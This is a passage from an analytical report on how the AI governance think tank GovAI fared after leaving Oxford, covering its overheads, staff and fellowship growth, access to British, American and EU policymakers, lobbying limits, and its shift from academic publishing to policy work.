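
- A gift for a department's general purposes can normally cover any amount of the charge.
- A gift for an academic post can contribute once it has covered the salary and other direct costs, usually at published rates per unit of cost.
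- A gift for student support or prizes almost certainly cannot contribute.
- Gifts for other purposes generally cannot.

GovAI did not say whether its money at Oxford came as trust gifts or research grants, so nobody outside can calculate what it paid.

Many charities also don't pay a university's overheads. According to *research funding*, a guide for researchers at Oxford Brookes, another university in the city, charities usually pay only the costs that a project directly incurs. Research councils typically pay 80% of the full economic cost. Suppose a project costs £100,000 in full, of which £60,000 is for a research assistant and travel. A research council would pay £80,000, while a typical charity would pay £60,000 and leave the university to find the other £40,000.

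The missing £40,000 would include things that an independent charity has to buy. The Healthcare Infection Society's *costings summary*, for example, lists buildings, shared administrators, finance, personnel and libraries among the costs the society will not fund. Universities receive some public money towards these costs. Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* show that Oxford's allocation from the charity support fund is £37.3 million, about a fifth of its quality-related research funding. As a charity, GovAI cannot draw on that fund, though its American grants might not have counted towards Oxford's allocation anyway.

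GovAI's donors may therefore have paid a smaller share of the real overheads while it was at Oxford. If so, the faculty or university covered the rest, which would have given them a reason to be wary of a fast-growing centre with charitable funding. GovAI also did not define overheads in its 2023 figures, so its $2.5 million for staff and contractors could include administrators whom a university would count as overhead.

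The evidence does not show that overheads fell. GovAI may have saved researchers time by needing fewer approvals, but this would not show up as a lower overhead rate.

### How the team grew

At its relaunch, GovAI named a core team of ten, including Anne le Roux, who managed operations. The team also included Dafoe, who worked at DeepMind, so GovAI had fewer than ten full-time employees.

By May 2024, GovAI counted 25 people: eight core researchers, nine Research Scholars on one-year visiting posts, and eight staff who did not do research. The core researchers included Robert Trager, who also had a job at Oxford, Anton Korinek, who had one at the University of Virginia, and Lennart Heim, who had one at RAND. The permanent research staff was therefore still small two and a half years after GovAI left Oxford. GovAI had counted nine core researchers in 2020, although it may have defined the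 term differently then.

The research team grew faster in 2025, from 11 to 17 people by GovAI's count. GovAI also took on 11 new Research Scholars that year but did not say whether the 17 included any of them. Three former scholars moved into longer-term research posts, so the visiting programme has also let GovAI try people out.

Staff outside research rose from about a third of the team on the 2024 list to about half on the 2026 list. By their titles, 28 of the 60 people on the 2026 list are researchers, including the director and visitors, and one is a policy adviser. The other 31 work in operations, communications, the talent programmes and research management. Many of them run fellowships or support researchers, so they are not all overhead, but GovAI has grown more in administration and training than in research since 2024.

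| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at year end | No figure | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Seasonal Fellows | 12 | 24 | 36 | 74 or 81 |
| Fellowship applications | No figure | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows as a share of applications | No figure | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% to 0.5% |

The staff figures include people on visiting posts. The acceptance rates are approximate, because some applicants may have applied in one year for a fellowship starting the next.

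### Fellows and applicants

The Seasonal Fellowship is a three-month programme in which people new to AI governance complete a supervised research project and meet others in the field. An early cohort had four members and little structure. Emma Bluemke, then GovAI's research manager, added question-and-answer sessions, career planning and practical policy work.

GovAI gave two totals for 2025 participants in the same report. Garfinkel wrote that 74 people took part, while the total in the section on training was 81. The higher number fits the report's other calculations, including a 125% increase on the 36 fellows of 2024. GovAI did not explain the difference, but by either count the programme at least doubled in a year. On its website, GovAI now says it has more than 100 participants a year. This is consistent with its plan for about 100 in 2026, but GovAI does not break the figure down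 by cohort there.

GovAI ran two cohorts in London in 2025 and its first in Washington. For 2026 it planned a track for people in communications, operations, fundraising and other non-research work. These changes are the best evidence for its claim to have more flexibility in developing programmes. A philosophy faculty would have had little academic reason to host trainees in fundraising, and a cohort in another country would have raised questions about employment and insurance.

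The rise in applications is harder to credit to the move. Applications increased 14-fold between 2023 and 2024, when GovAI had been outside Oxford for more than two years. GovAI attributed the rise to growing interest in the field and noted more applicants who were mid-career or later. Wider advertising, an easier application form or AI tools that help people write applications could also have contributed.

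Garfinkel also wrote that applications had grown more than 100-fold in three years, which implies fewer than 97 applications in 2021. But GovAI accepted seven fellows in 2020 and said they were about 5% of applicants, which implies about 140 applicants that year. Either applications fell during the year of the move or GovAI counted them differently. By the 2020 estimate, applications rose about 70-fold from 2020 to 2024.

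A lower acceptance rate shows that GovAI had more applicants to choose from and had to spend more time choosing, but it does not show that the fellows became better. The number of places depends on money, office space and supervisors, and GovAI increasingly used supervisors from outside its own staff.

### What former fellows said about their careers

In 2024 GovAI ran what it called its first comprehensive survey of former fellows. The average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by one year and increased their future impact in the field by 50%. GovAI did not say how many people it asked, how many replied or how it worded the questions.

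Both estimates require respondents to imagine what would have happened without the fellowship. Someone who found a good job afterwards may credit the programme, even though GovAI selected them because they were already promising. Former fellows with successful careers in AI governance may also have been more likely to reply. "Impact" has no agreed unit, and a few very large answers could raise the average.

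The survey is more useful as evidence of what fellows valued. They said the professional contacts they made through GovAI had contributed a lot to their later careers. GovAI responded by holding more events for former fellows, including its first reunion in 2025.

GovAI could get better evidence of the fellowship's effect by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The two groups would have similar abilities and ambitions, so a large difference in their later jobs would be easier to attribute to the fellowship. GovAI received 9,700 applications in one year, so it should have enough near misses. Its database of former fellows' careers cannot, on its own, show what would have happened to them without the fellowship.

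The evidence for GovAI's remote Policy Programme is similarly limited. Sixteen people completed the 12-week course in 2025, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. This figure represents at most 14 or 15 people and measures their satisfaction, not what they learned or did next.

### What happened to the relaunch plans

At the relaunch, GovAI was firm about its planned conference and student prizes but more tentative about extra policy advice, grantmaking and scholarships.

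| Plan in 2021 | Outcome in GovAI's reports for 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Continue the fellowship twice a year | Delivered, with three cohorts in 2025 |
| Hold a conference for the field | Changed to a narrower event in 2024 |
| Award student research prizes | Not mentioned |
| Explore more policy advice | Delivered |
| Possibly make grants | Not mentioned |
| Possibly offer scholarships | No student scholarships mentioned |

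GovAI planned to hold the conference every year and, in its review of 2021, scheduled the first for autumn 2022. Its reports for 2023 to 2025 do not include an annual conference for the field. The closest equivalent, the November 2024 conference with the UK's AI Security Institute, dealt only with companies' safety frameworks.

Research Scholar posts are temporary research jobs, and many holders already have professional experience, so the posts do not replace the possible scholarships. GovAI supported 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025. It also added programmes that it had not mentioned at the relaunch, including the Policy Programme and mentoring for women entering the field.

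GovAI had warned that it might adjust or stop activities if it was not convinced of their impact, so it broke no promise by dropping the prizes. But it did not explain what it had learned from most of the abandoned plans, so readers cannot tell whether it tested them, lacked the staff or found better uses for its money. It has met its more recent fellowship targets more reliably. It hosted 36 fellows in 2024, one fewer than planned, and exceeded its plan for more than 60 in 2025.

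### The time spent on two reorganizations

Leaving Oxford was GovAI's main priority in 2021. According to GovAI, it took several months and depended particularly on Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and le Roux. They found a fiscal sponsor, reorganized the management, built a website and raised money.

GovAI did not publish the hours spent on the move, so any estimate is rough. If the three spent half their time on it for three months, it took 4.5 person-months. If they worked on it full-time for six months, it took 18. A full-time team of ten works 120 person-months a year, so the move would have used between 4% and 15% of that capacity. The real share was probably higher, because some of the ten had other jobs. GovAI still published a long list of research that year, although work on some of those papers began before the move.

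The separation from EV in 2024 took more of GovAI's time, but GovAI gave too little detail to make a similar estimate. Its operations team more than doubled in size that year, and GovAI planned to spend part of the first half of 2025 building new administrative systems.

The operations team changed leaders several times during this period. Georg Arndt, the chief of staff, temporarily led the team from summer 2023 until GovAI hired Ryan Fugate. Abraham Rowe replaced Fugate in June 2025, and by 2026 Katherine Gilmore was head of operations and Rowe was no longer on the staff list.

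The sponsorship let GovAI put off running its own payroll, accounts and legal compliance until it had more money and staff. Founding its own charity in 2021 would have avoided the second reorganization, but a team with one operations manager would have had to do all of this work from the start.

### Growth in demand after 2022

GovAI would probably have had more money and applicants after 2022 wherever it was based. The British government held the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and founded what is now the AI Security Institute. The United States issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union was completing its AI Act. GovAI wrote that there were more job openings in AI governance than ever before and that policymakers' interest had grown tremendously.

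GovAI's full-time staff reached only about 20 by the end of 2023, and its biggest annual increases in applications, fellows and spending came in 2024 and 2025. If escaping Oxford's procedures had been the main cause of this growth, more of it would probably have come in the first two years. But a new organization also needs time to hire managers and raise money, so the move may still have helped despite the delay.

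A better test would be a similar AI governance group that had stayed at a university. FHI is not a suitable comparison because its freeze prevented it from responding to the same demand. Oxford later supported work on AI governance in another part of the university, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Trager's other employer. But that group was new and did not face the same faculty or dispute.

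Demand and funding explain the size of GovAI's growth better than its legal form does. Leaving Oxford mattered because it let GovAI make use of both. If GovAI had still been a team within FHI in 2023, it could have attracted the same donors and applicants but still lacked permission to hire.

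## Access to policymakers after the move

GovAI has had far more contact with governments since it left Oxford. It has lent staff to the British civil service, its head of policy helped draft a European code of practice, and it now has offices in London and Washington. A university centre could have done most of this. The biggest change came in 2023, when many governments began looking for advice on AI at the same time. GovAI's annual reports are the main source on these contacts, and they seldom record what officials did with the advice.

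### Routes to a decision-maker

| Route | GovAI's use of it | Could a centre at Oxford have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Reports on regulation, open models and computing power | Yes, and GovAI did |
| Private memos | Advice to British officials in 2023 | Yes, but for little academic credit |
| Consultation responses | Six from January 2023 to March 2024 | Yes, GovAI sent one in 2020 |
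| Secondments | Staff lent to the UK technology department, the AI Security Institute and the OECD | Yes, with the university's consent |
| Official appointments | A vice-chair for the EU code of practice | Yes, academics held similar posts |
| Alumni in government | Former fellows in British, American and EU bodies | Yes, but on a smaller scale without a large fellowship |

Anyone can read a paper or consultation response and compare it with later policy. Memos and secondments are harder to assess because GovAI does not publish the memos or describe what its secondees worked on. This private work may well have more effect, since officials can ask for exactly what they need.

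A secondment requires an agreement between the employer and the host, so at Oxford the university would have had to sign it. This would have taken time, but Oxford made agreements with government, such as its 2021 contract with the Cabinet Office for Covid-19 research.

GovAI lists the US Senate, the Department of War, the Department of Commerce, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office among the places where its alumni "have held roles". It does not specify whether they got those jobs after their time at GovAI, and some fellows are mid-career and may have worked in government first. A former fellow in a ministry works for that ministry, so GovAI has a contact there but no say in its decisions.

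### Britain and the 2023 summit

In November 2023 the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit, which 28 countries attended. GovAI wrote memos for British officials that year and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of AI policy. Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim published a blog post on what the summit should try to achieve, and GovAI spoke at the event.

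GovAI described the secondments as help with implementation, so the secondees may have spent more time carrying out policy than shaping it. It did not name them in its account of the year's policy work, or state how long they stayed or who paid them. Readers can compare the blog post with the summit's results, but they cannot do the same with the private advice.

The secondments continued after the summit. In 2024 GovAI had people at DSIT and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. It also began hosting two secondees who worked in a unit that studies future trends at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. GovAI treats these placements partly as training for its Research Scholars.

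GovAI and the AI Security Institute also worked together on safety cases, an idea from other industries where accidents can be catastrophic. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. GovAI's researchers helped outline one for cyberattacks, in which a developer argues that a model is safe to release because its hacking abilities are too weak to raise the risk significantly. A developer with a more capable model could not rely on this argument and would have to show that its safeguards are effective.

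There is some outside evidence of this collaboration. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the American senator Ted Cruz wrote that GovAI had research collaborations with the institute, citing a page by Geoffrey Irving on the institute's website. Cruz was attacking GovAI, so he had no reason to flatter it.

GovAI has had less visible success with British legislation, despite regular access to the officials concerned. In October 2024 it held a workshop on the government's planned frontier AI bill with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The following July, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traced the history of British AI policy and proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI. But the government did not legislate, and its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

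### American agencies and the Senate

In January 2024 GovAI joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that sets technical standards. The consortium had more than 200 members, including companies and universities, so membership was not a sign of unusual influence. Foreign institutions may have found it harder to join, but GovAI was still a project of a British charity at the time, so leaving Oxford probably did not help it in this respect.

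NIST was GovAI's main contact in the US government in 2024. GovAI took part in the consortium and answered three of the agency's requests for information. Cruz wrote that NIST's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models cites GovAI several times, and concluded that GovAI seemed to have helped shape it. The citations are better evidence of influence than consortium membership is, because NIST staff chose which work to use. They do not show which recommendations NIST would have left out without GovAI.

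Between January 2023 and March 2024, GovAI's researchers contributed to six responses to government consultations, five in the United States and one in Britain. The subjects included export controls on AI chips, how to hold AI developers accountable, and whether governments should test models for their usefulness to autocrats. GovAI reported more extensive advice in Britain, so the public record is a poor guide to where it spent its time.

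Anton Korinek, an economist on GovAI's core research team, gave a written statement on AI and jobs to the Senate's AI Insight Forum in November 2023. GovAI described this as testimony, but the forums were meetings between senators and invited experts, not formal committee hearings. Korinek also worked at the University of Virginia, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published his statement, so either connection could have led to the invitation. He had been a GovAI affiliate since at least 2020, so his connection to GovAI did not depend on its leaving Oxford.

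### The EU code of practice

In 2024, Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, became a vice-chair for the systemic-risk part of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and he continued in the role into 2025. The Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The code describes how companies can meet those duties.

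A vice-chair helps write the text, a more direct role than answering a consultation, since officials may not use the reply. Anderljung shared the work with other chairs and vice-chairs, and companies and civil society groups commented on the drafts. It is therefore hard to attribute any particular clause to him, let alone to GovAI.

The European Commission also appointed academics to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Anderljung could plausibly have held the post as an Oxford researcher, though he might not have had time for it if the university had expected him to teach or publish more.

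The appointment also brought a new conflict of interest. GovAI was advising AI companies on their safety frameworks while Anderljung was helping to write a code for those companies to follow. His knowledge of the companies' practices was probably useful, but the companies could have learned from GovAI how the drafters were thinking, though there is no evidence that they did.

Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre on which systems the AI Act covers. In 2025 Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher, began work on a second code, about telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

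### One paper, from publication to testimony

GovAI documents the policy use of *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, more fully than that of any other paper. Its 24 authors argued that the most capable models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and the abilities tend to spread to other developers. They proposed safety standards and discussed ways to enforce them, including licences. Anderljung and Korinek also wrote a shorter version for *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security that many American officials read.

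GovAI reported that expert witnesses had cited the paper in testimony to the Senate and the House of Representatives, and that the interim version of an international report on AI safety had also cited it. GovAI linked to Bengio's Senate testimony from July 2023 and to House testimony by a witness named Hammond. Bengio, who already favoured stronger regulation, also led the international report, so two of the three citations came from his work.

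GovAI says it has also supported the international report, so the report's citation of the paper is weaker evidence of GovAI's reach than a citation from an unconnected project would be. The support does not make the citation improper, since the paper was one of the first detailed treatments of its subject.

A witness may cite a paper to support a view they already hold, so a citation is weaker evidence of influence than an official changing a decision after reading the paper, or a law containing an idea that had no other obvious source. The idea of licensing had several other obvious sources. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged Congress to adopt it. According to Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND sent a detailed licensing proposal to other policy groups in April 2023, three months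 before the paper came out, and claimed that about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later included licences in their plan for AI legislation, but the plan did not become law in that Congress. The paper probably gave supporters of licensing better arguments, but the citations do not show that it made licensing more likely.

GovAI's other claims vary in strength. Its 2023 report on open models became the basis for a planned OECD report, which would mean an official body had directly reused its analysis. A claim about computing power is less convincing. GovAI researchers proposed in 2023 that cloud companies be required to check their customers' identities, and GovAI wrote that the US government was now exploring such measures. But the presidential order it linked to as evidence dates from January 2021, so the government had the idea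 more than two years before the paper.

### London and Washington

GovAI moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025 and held an official opening on 5 June. It wanted to be closer to policymakers and other nonprofits, and to recruit from a larger pool. The move made meetings easier, although London is only about an hour from Oxford by train. In 2024, before the move, GovAI had already organized discussions with two London policy institutes, Chatham House and the Tony Blair Institute.

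The new office seems to have attracted senior guests. At an event there in November 2025, GovAI hosted Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. People from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also spoke. In September, GovAI held a private discussion for 10 to 15 experts on whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China on AI.

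GovAI took longer to build a presence in Washington. In 2025 it expanded its American work, hiring a coordinator for a Washington fellowship that began in October and taking on two Research Scholars to work on US policy. It has since opened an office in the city.

The subjects of this work changed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. GovAI's American research in 2025 covered the promotion of AI exports, better government data on AI and jobs, and the cost of building data centres. Its report on data centres found little overall difference in cost between the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Energy was cheaper in America, but construction cost more and permits took longer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, also published an article by GovAI researchers on how the Department of Labor could carry out its part of the administration's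 AI Action Plan.

For 2026, GovAI planned more work on the Action Plan, American competitiveness and help for workers whose jobs AI might affect. It also scheduled a round of its remote Policy Programme for congressional and executive staff and think-tank researchers, to run from September to November. In early 2023, it had tried an eight-week version for people in American policy.

This agenda is much closer to the administration's priorities than licensing was. GovAI may have decided that it could be most useful on questions officials were already asking. It may also have avoided subjects that would lose it access, a serious problem for an organization that advises on regulation. Its continued research on biological weapons and company safety frameworks partly counts against the second explanation.

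### How much lobbying a US charity may do

GovAI's American parent is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it can lobby only within limits. US tax law defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, usually by telling legislators or the public what to think of a particular bill. Balanced research that gives readers the facts to form their own view does not count, even if it reaches a conclusion. Technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing is also exempt. Comments to an agency on its rules or standards are not lobbying either, so the limits did not apply to GovAI's responses to NIST requests.

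By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a test with no fixed percentage. A charity can choose a clearer limit based on its spending for charitable purposes:

- 20% of the first $500,000
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total limit of $1 million

If all $11.9 million that GovAI spent in 2025 counted, its limit under this option would be $745,000 ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $520,000). It could spend at most a quarter of that on appeals to the public. The limit could be lower, because some of its British subsidiary's spending might not count. GovAI's annual reports don't list lobbying spending separately, so outsiders cannot tell how close it comes to the limit.

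The US tax authority ruled in 1973 that trying to influence foreign legislation can count as lobbying, so GovAI's work on a British bill is not automatically exempt. Oxford is also a charity, and British law allows charities to campaign for policy changes that serve their purposes, but not to support political parties. GovAI therefore faced legal restrictions both before and after it left Oxford, and the American rules are in some respects more precise.

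### The Cruz letter

GovAI had more trouble with another American law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organization to register with the Department of Justice. On 21 November 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general that GovAI should have registered but had not.

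His examples were GovAI's answers to government consultations, its appearance at the Senate forum, and its joint conference with the UK's AI Security Institute, held in San Francisco that week. He also wrote that GovAI staff had "personally lobbied policymakers" in Washington. He cited GovAI's annual report, which states only that Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers there.

The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, presented the letter as a request for the department to investigate. In the letter itself, Cruz asked for documents to help his own investigation, as FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported. A GovAI spokesperson told Coulter that GovAI was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*,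 2024).

Cruz's legal argument had gaps. FARA requires the agent of a foreign principal to register, but Cruz described GovAI as the principal. He cited the conference and the research with the institute, but did not identify any payment or instruction from a foreign government. He also called GovAI's American branch "merely a shell subsidiary" of a British organization. GovAI says the American charity is the parent, though GovAI had left its British fiscal sponsor only six days before the letter, and Cruz had checked some of his sources in October.

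FARA exempts academic work, but Cruz argued that the exemption did not apply because GovAI also advocated policies. A university centre doing the same work would have faced the same objection, but a senator might have found it harder to portray an Oxford professor as a foreign agent than a think tank that few Americans had heard of.

### Criticism of groups with the same funders

Cruz named GovAI, but the best-known criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy focused on other groups. Politico's 2023 article described how Open Philanthropy funded, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also covered the funder's grants to RAND, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

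Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that attention to distant dangers would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing, which *Frontier AI Regulation* had considered, would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

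Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, answered that regulation of the most advanced models would burden rich companies most and so help smaller ones. He also denied that financial interests motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their views on long-term risk. Both supporters and critics told Politico that such groups had influence because Congress lacked technical staff of its own.

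GovAI has several links to the groups in the article. Zwetsloot was a GovAI affiliate in 2020, Heim moved from GovAI to RAND, and Anderljung is also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security. Stretton's argument could apply to GovAI's secondees, who worked in ministries on the subject GovAI's funders care about most. GovAI could answer that it was filling the same shortage of expertise, but that answer would be more convincing if GovAI published who its secondees were and what they did.

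Politico also wrote that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on advanced AI. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* had heard similar worries before the 2023 summit but found that the programme left plenty of room for other subjects. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) made the broader complaint that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

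These critics disagree about what is wrong. Raji and AlgorithmWatch want more attention to the harm AI does now. Cruz objected that GovAI used unemployment and inequality to justify regulation, and called this left-wing social policy. GovAI's later research on jobs partly addresses the first complaint but could draw more objections like Cruz's.

### Whether leaving Oxford made the difference

GovAI had some access to policymakers before it left Oxford. In 2020 it advised the European Commission on the white paper that preceded the AI Act, and it hosted a workshop on AI and international stability with the Center for a New American Security. Several of its affiliates worked at CSET in Washington. Leung, its most prominent former researcher in the British government, was at GovAI while it was still part of Oxford.

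University groups also gained access to policymakers once governments wanted advice. CSET is part of Georgetown, in Washington, and its executive director testified to a Senate panel in 2023 about long-term risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, far more than GovAI has received. CSET's example suggests that money and location matter more for access than whether a group belongs to a university.

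The timing also suggests that demand from policymakers was the main explanation. GovAI described 2023 as the year when policymakers "quite abruptly" became aware of what AI might do, and reported its large increase in government work for that year. A group at Oxford with enough staff could have responded to the same requests.

The move probably increased GovAI's access to policymakers mainly by letting it hire. Had it stayed at Oxford, FHI's hiring freeze would have left it with few people to send to DSIT in 2023 or to replace them while they were away. The move helped more directly in Washington, where GovAI could employ people and run a fellowship through its own American charity without asking a British university to do so.

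## Academic standing after the move

GovAI left Oxford in 2021, though several of its researchers still hold university posts. It has since published more research, but a smaller share of its listed publications has appeared in academic journals and conferences. It now calls itself a think tank. Leaving Oxford explains part of this change, but GovAI had begun to write more for policymakers before it left.

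### What Oxford provided

| Asset | At Oxford | Since the exit |
|---|---|---|
| The university's name | GovAI was an Oxford centre | Lost, though some individuals have Oxford posts |
| Academic titles | Dafoe was an associate professor | GovAI gives its own titles, and some members have university ones |
| Doctoral supervision | Possible through academic staff | Lost, so members take doctorates elsewhere |
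| Research ethics review | University committees | No published procedure, but partners' universities can review joint work |
| Library access | University libraries | Certain only for people with university posts |
| Public research grants | European Research Council | No public research funder named |
| Job protection | Academic freedom, but often short contracts | Ordinary employment contracts |

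GovAI could no longer call itself an Oxford centre after it left, but it kept links to the university. At the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI, and GovAI worked in the same building. A podcast page from that period, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, introduced him first as an Oxford research fellow and then as GovAI's acting director. FHI has since closed, but a newer Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists Garfinkel as a postdoctoral researcher, as does the Oxford Martin School's page *Ben Garfinkel*. Neither gives his hours or pay, and he runs GovAI, so he may spend little time on the Oxford post.

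GovAI still uses titles such as "research fellow" and "visiting fellow", but it now awards them itself, and it cannot make anyone a professor. It has partly made up for this by working closely with people who already have academic jobs. In 2024 GovAI said its core research team included academics it did not officially employ, such as Robert Trager and Anton Korinek.

Academics at an Oxford centre can supervise doctoral students, who receive their degrees from the university. As an independent nonprofit, GovAI cannot award doctorates, so its researchers who are working towards one do so at other institutions. In May 2024 Jonas Schuett was completing a doctorate in law in Frankfurt, Alan Chan was finishing one in machine learning at the Quebec institute Mila, and Peter Wills was a doctoral student in Oxford's law faculty.

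Universities normally require an ethics committee to approve research on people, which includes much of GovAI's survey work. After the move, GovAI researchers led a survey that asked experts about 50 possible safety practices for AI companies. GovAI's annual reports do not describe an ethics procedure, so outsiders cannot tell who reviewed such studies. A partner's university may review joint projects, such as a paper on American local officials' views of AI that GovAI listed in 2025 and that Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, co-wrote.

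Library access is probably a smaller loss, because many AI papers are free online. Journals in law, economics and political science more often require a subscription. Researchers who also hold university posts can normally read these journals through their university, but GovAI has to pay for access for its other researchers or rely on free versions.

In its last full year at Oxford, GovAI thanked the European Research Council, an EU body that funds academic research. The council's grants usually support a named researcher at a host institution, so the money may have been for one person's project. GovAI has not named a public research funder in its reports since leaving Oxford. Nonprofits can qualify for some public research grants, but often must first show that they are suitable research organizations.

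British universities have a legal duty to protect academics who express unpopular opinions within the law. This duty protected GovAI's researchers less than it might seem, because FHI's contracts were short and the faculty could decline to renew them. Some of GovAI's academic partners have much stronger protection. Zhang, for example, was an assistant professor in August 2025, according to GovAI, and an associate professor by 2026. At American universities, that promotion normally comes with tenure, which makes it hard to dismiss someone over their findings.

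### Counting the publications

The count below uses the main research lists in GovAI's annual reports. It leaves out blog posts, opinion articles, talks and separate lists of affiliates' work. An item counts as an academic paper if GovAI names or links to an academic journal, or a conference that reviews papers before accepting them. Forthcoming papers count too.

Everything else counts as a preprint or report. A preprint is a paper that its authors release without waiting for peer review, in which other experts check the work for a journal or conference. This group also includes a 2020 book chapter and a 2021 comment article in *Nature*, because publishers often review such pieces differently. Policy submissions are responses to government consultations and statements to legislators.

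| | 2020 | 2021 | January 2023 to March 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 12 | 11 | 8 | No venues given |
| Preprints and reports | 5 | 13 | 29 | Up to 28 |
| All research items | 17 | 24 | 37 | 28 |
| Academic papers as a share | 71% | 46% | 22% | Unknown |
| Policy submissions | 1 | None listed | 7 | No separate list |

The 2023 report covers 15 months. Scaled to a year, it lists about six academic papers and 30 research items, compared with 12 papers and 17 research items in 2020. GovAI counted over 60 outputs for the 15 months, including policy submissions, blog posts and opinion articles, but its lists contain 59 different items because the three papers it highlighted appear twice.

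GovAI included three papers on both its 2020 and 2021 lists, first as forthcoming and then as published. Without them, the 2020 list would have 14 items, nine of them academic papers (64%).

The change in the format of the lists is a bigger problem. In 2020 and 2021 GovAI named the journal or conference for each paper. Its 2023 report gave only titles, authors and links, and 19 of the 29 preprints and reports link to GovAI's own website. Some of these 19 may also have appeared in journals. If seven had, the annual number of academic papers would match the 2020 figure. But the share would match only if at least 18 had, so the fall in the share is much more certain than the fall in the number.

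The 2025 list can't support a comparison because GovAI named no journals or conferences that year, and almost every link leads to its own website or a preprint. The list also omits some academic work. The page on Benjamin Harack at Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations lists a paper from the 2025 proceedings of FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Vinay Hiremath, a co-author, was a GovAI Research Scholar that year, but GovAI did not list the paper.

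Some of the classifications are debatable. This report counts essays in *Asia Policy* and the *Journal of Democracy* as academic papers, although such journals may not send every essay to outside reviewers. Reclassifying these essays would change each year's count by one. Publishing practices also differ by field. Political scientists may wait years for a journal to publish their work, economists circulate working papers while they wait, and computer scientists publish mostly at conferences. Academic papers' share of GovAI's publications could therefore have fallen just because it hired people from different fields.

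### Who wrote the academic papers

Allan Dafoe co-wrote 11 of the 12 academic papers for 2020 and six of the 11 for 2021. His move to DeepMind therefore removed the person most responsible for GovAI's journal articles, and would have done so even if GovAI had stayed at Oxford.

By 2023 other people had taken over the academic writing. Schuett wrote or co-wrote five of the eight academic papers in that report, Korinek two and Chan one. Schuett's included two articles in law journals, one on risk management in the EU's AI Act and one on how AI regulations should define what they cover. Korinek's guide to using AI in economic research appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, one of the main journals in his field. Chan's paper, on how to track the activities of AI agents, was for FAccT.

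Korinek was a professor, and Schuett and Chan were finishing doctorates, so all three had their own reasons to publish in academic venues. Each of the eight papers had at least one author with such a tie to academia. GovAI could still produce peer-reviewed research outside Oxford, but apparently mainly through people whose careers or degrees required it.

This makes GovAI's academic output vulnerable to a few departures. Korinek was leading its work on the economics of AI in May 2024 but was no longer on its list of staff and affiliates in August 2025. GovAI has continued to publish on economics, mainly through Sam Manning, but it has lost a professor respected by other economists.

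### From research centre to think tank

GovAI changed its description of itself in stages. At the relaunch, it said it was building "a global research community" and that its core research would remain largely the same. In its report on 2023, it described its mission as helping important institutions make better decisions. On its current website, GovAI calls itself a think tank and says it was an "academic center" while at Oxford.

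In 2021, GovAI said it was founded in 2018 as part of FHI at Oxford. It now says it was founded at Yale in 2016.

GovAI now produces "bespoke analysis" for governments and companies alongside its published research. An academic centre might also advise outsiders privately, but it would normally present published work as its main product, because other scholars can read and criticize that work.

In 2021 GovAI sorted most of its publications by academic field, with headings for political science, economics, history and computer science. In 2025 it grouped its research by policy problems such as risk management, threat modelling and the regulation of advanced AI.

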